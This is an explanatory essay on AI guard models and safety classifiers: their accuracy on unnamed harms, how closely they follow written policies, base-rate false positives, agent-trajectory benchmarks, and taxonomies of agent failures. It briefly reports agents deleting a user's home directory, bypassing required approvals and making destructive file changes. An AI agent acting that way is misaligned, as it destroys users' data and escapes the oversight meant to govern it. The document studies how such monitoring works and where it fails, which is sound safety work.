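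A safeguard may catch a new harm that resembles an old one, even if no category names it, but will probably miss one that people express in ordinary language. Image classifiers may be worse at catching unnamed harms. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that even LlavaGuard, which was designed to take account of policies, can't recognise harms outside its predefined list.

Models that read a policy have had mixed results. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of items, the smaller one on 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal tool on 52.2%. This standard is very strict. With ten policies, a model that was right about each one 93% of the time would get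 all ten right only 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these models on complex risks.

A model can also do well on such tests without following the written policy closely. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and asked models to judge the content again. A model that followed the policy should now have called the content safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, called it safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned step by step. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply users' own rules, did so in only 36%. Its accuracy also fell by 7.4 percentage points when the researchers changed the order of the rules.

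These results cast some doubt on the claim in *DynaGuard* (2025) that the model does well on rules it has not seen. The model may often rely on a general idea of what is harmful instead of the rules it is given. But some of the content may have broken one of the remaining rules, in which case the model was right to keep flagging it. Li and colleagues were also promoting a competing model.

When Li and colleagues removed the entire policy, the guard models they tested labelled almost everything safe, so a guard model may not be able to fall back on a general idea of harm when no rule covers something. A developer also can't assume that a model will apply a new rule against something that looks harmless. The developer would have to test the rule on real examples, which are scarce for a new harm.

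Reading a policy carefully also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI says that in some recent launches it used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. To save time in areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs a small, fast classifier that picks out relevant content for a reasoning model to review. This works well for known subjects, but a new harm outside them would not reach the reasoning model by this route, however good that model was.

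*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models in eight domains, such as social media, and found that each did well in some and poorly in others. Newer versions of the same model tended to handle a wider range of risks but were not always better at the common ones.

### Why are most flags for a rare harm wrong?

Suppose a harm occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The table shows the expected results for ten million conversations.

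| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 |

share of flags that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

This problem also arises with signs of psychosis among ChatGPT users, but it is worse here because the harm is much rarer. Catching the ten harmful conversations still missed would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the developer would have to reduce the share of harmless conversations that get flagged to about 0.0009%.

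On benchmarks, current guard models make far more mistakes than this imaginary one. Across seven sets of test prompts, the smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* missed 9.5% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about 430,000 of the ten million conversations, and only about one flag in 4,750 would be right. It would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary conversations, because benchmarks contain many deliberately difficult prompts. Its developers also attribute most of the apparent misses to labelling mistakes in the benchmarks.

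A second check can remove most of the wrong flags. If another model reviews the 10,090 flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the rest, 81 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones remain. In practice it would probably clear fewer of the harmless conversations, since a second model is more likely to wrongly flag a conversation that the first one wrongly flagged.

How many wrong flags a developer can tolerate depends on how it responds to a flag. Showing a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it does little damage, but reporting that many innocent people to the police would be indefensible. A classifier far too inaccurate for banning users can still help find cases for staff to study.

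### When an agent causes the harm

Platforms wrote most of the older categories to cover people who post harmful material, and AI developers adapted them to cover people who ask for it. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, can cause harm even when nobody has posted or asked for anything harmful. One Reddit user in Rowe and colleagues' study came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. The person harmed was the user, and deleting files is often a legitimate step in a task.

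Harm categories written for single messages barely cover harms from AI agents that use tools. Of the 14 Llama Guard categories in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), only "code interpreter abuse" concerns the use of tools, and its example is creating malicious browser extensions. Rowe and colleagues found that posts about agents' privacy and security problems rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released more capable agents and several high-profile incidents illustrated the risks.

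Most guard models also have trouble with the format of an agent's work. Pham and colleagues tested several of them on ATBench, which contains step-by-step records of agents using tools, and on PolicyGuardBench, which tests compliance with written policies.

| Model | Main training or purpose | F1 on agent records | F1 on written policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Single prompts and replies | 7.3 | 59.5 |
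| Qwen3Guard, smallest version | Single prompts and replies | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| PolicyGuard | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 |
| AgentDoG | Agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 |
| UniGuard | The same cases in several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 |

The same small Qwen3Guard model scored between 75 and 85 on single prompts. Llama Guard 3 scored 7.3, so it caught only about 4% of the unsafe agent records if at least half of its flags were right.

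To make UniGuard, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases and presented each in up to five formats: a prompt, a reply, a longer conversation, a record of one agent and a record of several agents working together. They trained the small Qwen3Guard model to classify each case the same way in every format. Its score on agent records rose from 9.8 to 66.4, which suggests that the unfamiliar format had caused much of the original low score.

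But a program that flagged every record in ATBench would also get an F1 score of 66.4. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports that ATBench contains 497 unsafe records and 503 safe ones. Such a program would catch all the unsafe records and be right in 49.7% of its flags. UniGuard may be much better than that at telling safe records from unsafe ones, but its F1 score alone doesn't show it. The same is true of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. Pham and colleagues also caution that they did not test UniGuard on entirely new kinds of harm.

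The same tests suggest that developers can't rely on a guard model's uncertainty to determine which unfamiliar cases go to a person, because the model may be confident when it is wrong. Every publicly available guard model tested had at least one unfamiliar format in which its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average.

### Categories for agents

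The AgentDoG paper, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues that a single list of harms can't describe what goes wrong with agents. It labels each unsafe record by where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm followed. For the deleted home directory, the source might be the agent's own faulty reasoning, the failure might be taking a destructive action without confirmation, and the harm might be the loss of the user's data. With a single list, a reviewer would have to choose one of these.

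The three questions stay the same for every kind of agent, but the answers can change. For OpenClaw, an agent that works across many applications, the researchers added failures such as bypassing a required approval. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they added destructive changes to a user's files. Someone still has to notice a new kind of failure before adding it. But if reviewers can't find a name for a failure, they can at least record where it began and what damage it did.

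Another option is to use fewer categories. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) argues that real requests often mix several risks, such as privacy and misuse, so forcing them into narrow categories makes decisions unreliable. It uses one broad "harmful" label and has the guard model explain the details in words. This label can cover harms that nobody has named, but those harms are then harder to count. Researchers had the same problem when European platforms relied heavily on vague categories in their reports to the EU database.

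### When a harm develops over months

Harms from long relationships with chatbots are also difficult to catch because they may not show up in a single conversation. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that uses a second language model to check each chatbot reply and warn the user about problems. The tool has 14 categories, including flattery and overconfidence, plus an "other" label for problems that fit none of them. Its categories deliberately cover only what a single chat transcript can show, and it checks only the latest exchange and a limited part of the conversation before it.

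Such a tool can flag one fawning reply, but it can't detect whether the user has stopped seeing friends over the past six months. Each conversation might look harmless by itself. To find the pattern, a company would have to link a person's conversations over a long period and infer their mental state, which many users would reasonably consider an invasion of privacy.

Warnings may also do little once a problem has been found. Elangovan and colleagues ran a two-week trial with 45 frequent chatbot users, and nearly all said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But this awareness did not necessarily lead to visible changes in how they used chatbots. Two weeks is probably too short to learn much about habits built up over months.

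Users grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and no filter could have prevented this because the harm came from the withdrawal rather than from anything the model wrote. Rowe and colleagues recommend that companies give users advance notice, retire models gradually and let people keep copies of their conversations. A company would have to write these as rules for its own conduct, but most harm taxonomies cover only what users do and what models write.
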